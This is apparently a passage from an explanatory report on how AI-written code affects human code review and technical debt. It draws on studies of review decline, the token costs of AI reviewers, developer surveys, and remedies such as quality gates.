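The agents added their work on the compiler directly to the shared code without active human intervention, so this is not a case of reviewers missing problems. Carlini relied on extensive tests and on GCC, an established compiler whose output could serve as a reference. He noticed that the agents often reimplemented existing functions, so he assigned one agent to merge duplicates. He rated the code's quality as reasonable but nowhere near an expert's. The compiler engineer Chris Lattner, who read the code after the project was public, judged it a competent textbook implementation, according to Willison (2026).

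This suggests that agents can produce a respectable design without line-by-line review, at least when the task is well understood and the tests are very good. Few companies have a second, trusted billing system to test theirs against. Even with those tests, Carlini found that new features and bug fixes frequently broke existing features towards the end of the project. He says he is uneasy about programmers deploying software they have never personally verified.

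Human review has thinned at ordinary companies but has not disappeared. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* covers 196,212 pull requests at the company that told its staff to double their output. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Approvals without a comment became about twice as common. The share of changes that the company later reverted stayed flat, which is reassuring about serious defects but is weak evidence about maintainability, because teams rarely revert a working change for being hard to extend.

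*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in open-source AI projects, where reviewers now write about half as many comments per thousand changed lines as in early 2024. Fewer than 30% of pull requests from people who run fleets of agents get a formal review from another person. Longer pull requests, or tools that fix minor problems before a person looks, could partly explain the fall in comments. Comments also became rarer on pull requests with no trace of AI, so the cause may be overloaded reviewers rather than anything about agents' code.

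### What an AI reviewer's token bill can show

Companies increasingly use agents as reviewers, and an agent's effort is easy to measure because the company pays for it by the token. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues tested whether code with a low CodeHealth score costs more to review. They had four agents review each of 465 merged pull requests, looking for problems with security, performance, design and logic. A fifth agent then made fixes. They repeated the process with three models.

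The researchers published their hypotheses in advance, although some review agents had started work the day before. Their main model was:

log(tokens) = *a* + *b* × CodeHealth + *c* × log(changed lines) + adjustments for language and project

Each extra point of CodeHealth multiplies the token cost by *e*^*b*. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *b* was −0.062, so each point reduced the cost by about 6% (*e*^−0.062 ≈ 0.94). The third column below compares a typical unhealthy pull request (score 2.8) with a typical healthy one (score 9.7).

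| Model | Tokens per extra point (95% range) | Typical healthy against unhealthy | Per extra point, adjusted for file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −6.1% (−8.6 to −3.4) | −35% | −0.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | −4.8% (−8.1 to −1.4) | −29% | −2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −3.5% (−6.8 to −0.1) | −22% | +1.8% |

The main model adjusts for the number of lines a pull request changed but not for the length of the files it changed. The model in the last column adjusts for both, and none of its figures is statistically significant. The researchers believe that poor design makes files long and that adjusting for file length therefore removes part of the effect they wanted to measure, but their data can't separate the effect of poor design from that of file length.

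The size of the change had the strongest link with the cost. The CodeHealth score mostly reflects older code, because the median pull request accounted for only 4.2% of the content in the files that CodeScene scored. A team that wants to reduce the extra cost associated with a low score would therefore probably do better to split up its long files than to reject untidy pull requests.

High token use by an agent doesn't necessarily mean that a person would struggle with the same code. The extra turns that agents took on unhealthy code resemble a confused reviewer rereading a change and looking up definitions, but the researchers decline to call this cognitive load because they measured only the agents' token use. Some of that use also comes from the agents' software, which showed at most 500 lines of a file at a time. Reading all of a 2,146-line file, the median in the unhealthy group, takes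 five requests, while a 128-line file takes one. A person who already knows the long file might go straight to the right function.

No people reviewed these pull requests, so the study's token counts can't be converted into human effort. Nobody checked whether the agents' comments were correct. Token use is probably a fair guide to how much code a reviewer has to look through, but a poor guide to how hard the change is to judge. An agent could read the short billing module for a few cents and report that one copy rounds down, while the engineer might need two days to find out why.

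### Who is responsible for the debt

The professionals in Jahan and colleagues' survey worried more about people and organisation than about code. The largest share, 73.0%, agreed that AI-assisted development may harm collaboration, learning or skills, and 70.1% agreed that heavy reliance on AI may create management problems, compared with 65.0% for code that is hard to maintain. These percentages are weak evidence because most of the statements were only that AI "may" cause a problem, which is easy to agree with.

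The individual accounts are more useful. One respondent had an AI-written approval system with six stages, where changing one value meant editing six places. That extra editing is a clear example of interest on technical debt. Another team spent two days debugging an AI-generated module and then rewrote it from scratch.

Responsibility for such code seems to become clear only after something goes wrong. One interviewee said that heavily AI-written code "basically belongs to no one anymore", while another said that when a problem reaches customers, "we're the ones to blame". Almost 90% of the survey respondents said they always or often verify AI's code, yet 47.4% had seen the quality of code review fall. Both can be true because a person can check every change but do so less carefully.

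Newman and colleagues found that reviewers now do work that used to be done before review. Of those surveyed, 56% said they spend more effort checking that a pull request solves the right problem, while 15% disagreed. 44% said pull request authors discuss designs with reviewers in advance less than they used to, while 20% disagreed. A reviewer may therefore be the first person to consider the design, and the first who could decide whether to accept the technical debt.

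Half of the respondents also found review less valuable for learning new ways to code. If people learn less from review in general, cognitive debt could grow even if every change is sound.

### Evidence for the main remedies

The developers in that survey rated organisational support for review as one of the most helpful strategies, along with having authors and tools check more before a pull request reaches a reviewer. These ratings are opinions from people who had used the strategies, and fewer than one in ten of those invited responded. There is a little more evidence on the other common proposals, but it is mixed.

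Several of Jahan's interviewees said smaller changes are easier for a person to review, and one kept prompts small to keep the resulting code small. But splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code to read, and it may increase the number of tokens an AI reviewer uses. In Gullstrand Heander and colleagues' results, a pull request with twice as many changed lines used only 25% to 51% more tokens. If the same pattern held for one pull request split in half, reviewing the two halves would use 32% to 60% more tokens than reviewing the whole. Making the code easier for a person to review is probably worth the extra tokens.

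**Quality gates** block a merge if a tool finds new flaws or a lower score. A gate that allowed no new SonarQube issues would have stopped at most 190 of the 1,210 bug fixes in Cynthia and colleagues' study, while taking almost none of reviewers' time. They recommend such checks but did not test whether the checks make later work easier. A gate also catches only what its tool measures. SonarQube found little duplication in those bug fixes, but a function that does the same thing as an existing one with different code would probably pass.

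A team also can't assume that an agent's fixes will improve the score. When Gullstrand Heander's fifth agent acted on the review comments, the median CodeHealth score didn't change. The score fell more often than it rose with all three models. The agent wasn't told to raise the score, so this isn't evidence against a gate that sends failing code back with the reasons.

**Stated design reasons** would make it easier to recover the rationale behind AI-generated code, a problem that 16 of Jahan's 20 interviewees described. Seven of them blamed missing comments or documentation. But more documentation does not necessarily help. Shape of Code's *investigating an llm generated c compiler* (2026) found a design guide in each of the compiler's 32 source directories, averaging 560 lines. The guides total about 18,000 lines, which would take 45 hours to read at an assumed rate of about 400 lines an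 hour. The blog's author thought the guides looked like edited versions of the prompts.

**AI reviewers** have been studied the most, and the evidence so far doesn't show that they reduce people's workload. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume, although many said it improved speed and quality. Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI, which could hide a benefit. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after open-source projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers had about 14% more comments to review per pull request and reviewed about 10% more pull requests.

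At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84% as human review declined. Extra comments may be worth the time if they reveal real problems, such as the odd rounding rule, but a person may still have to decide what to do about each comment.
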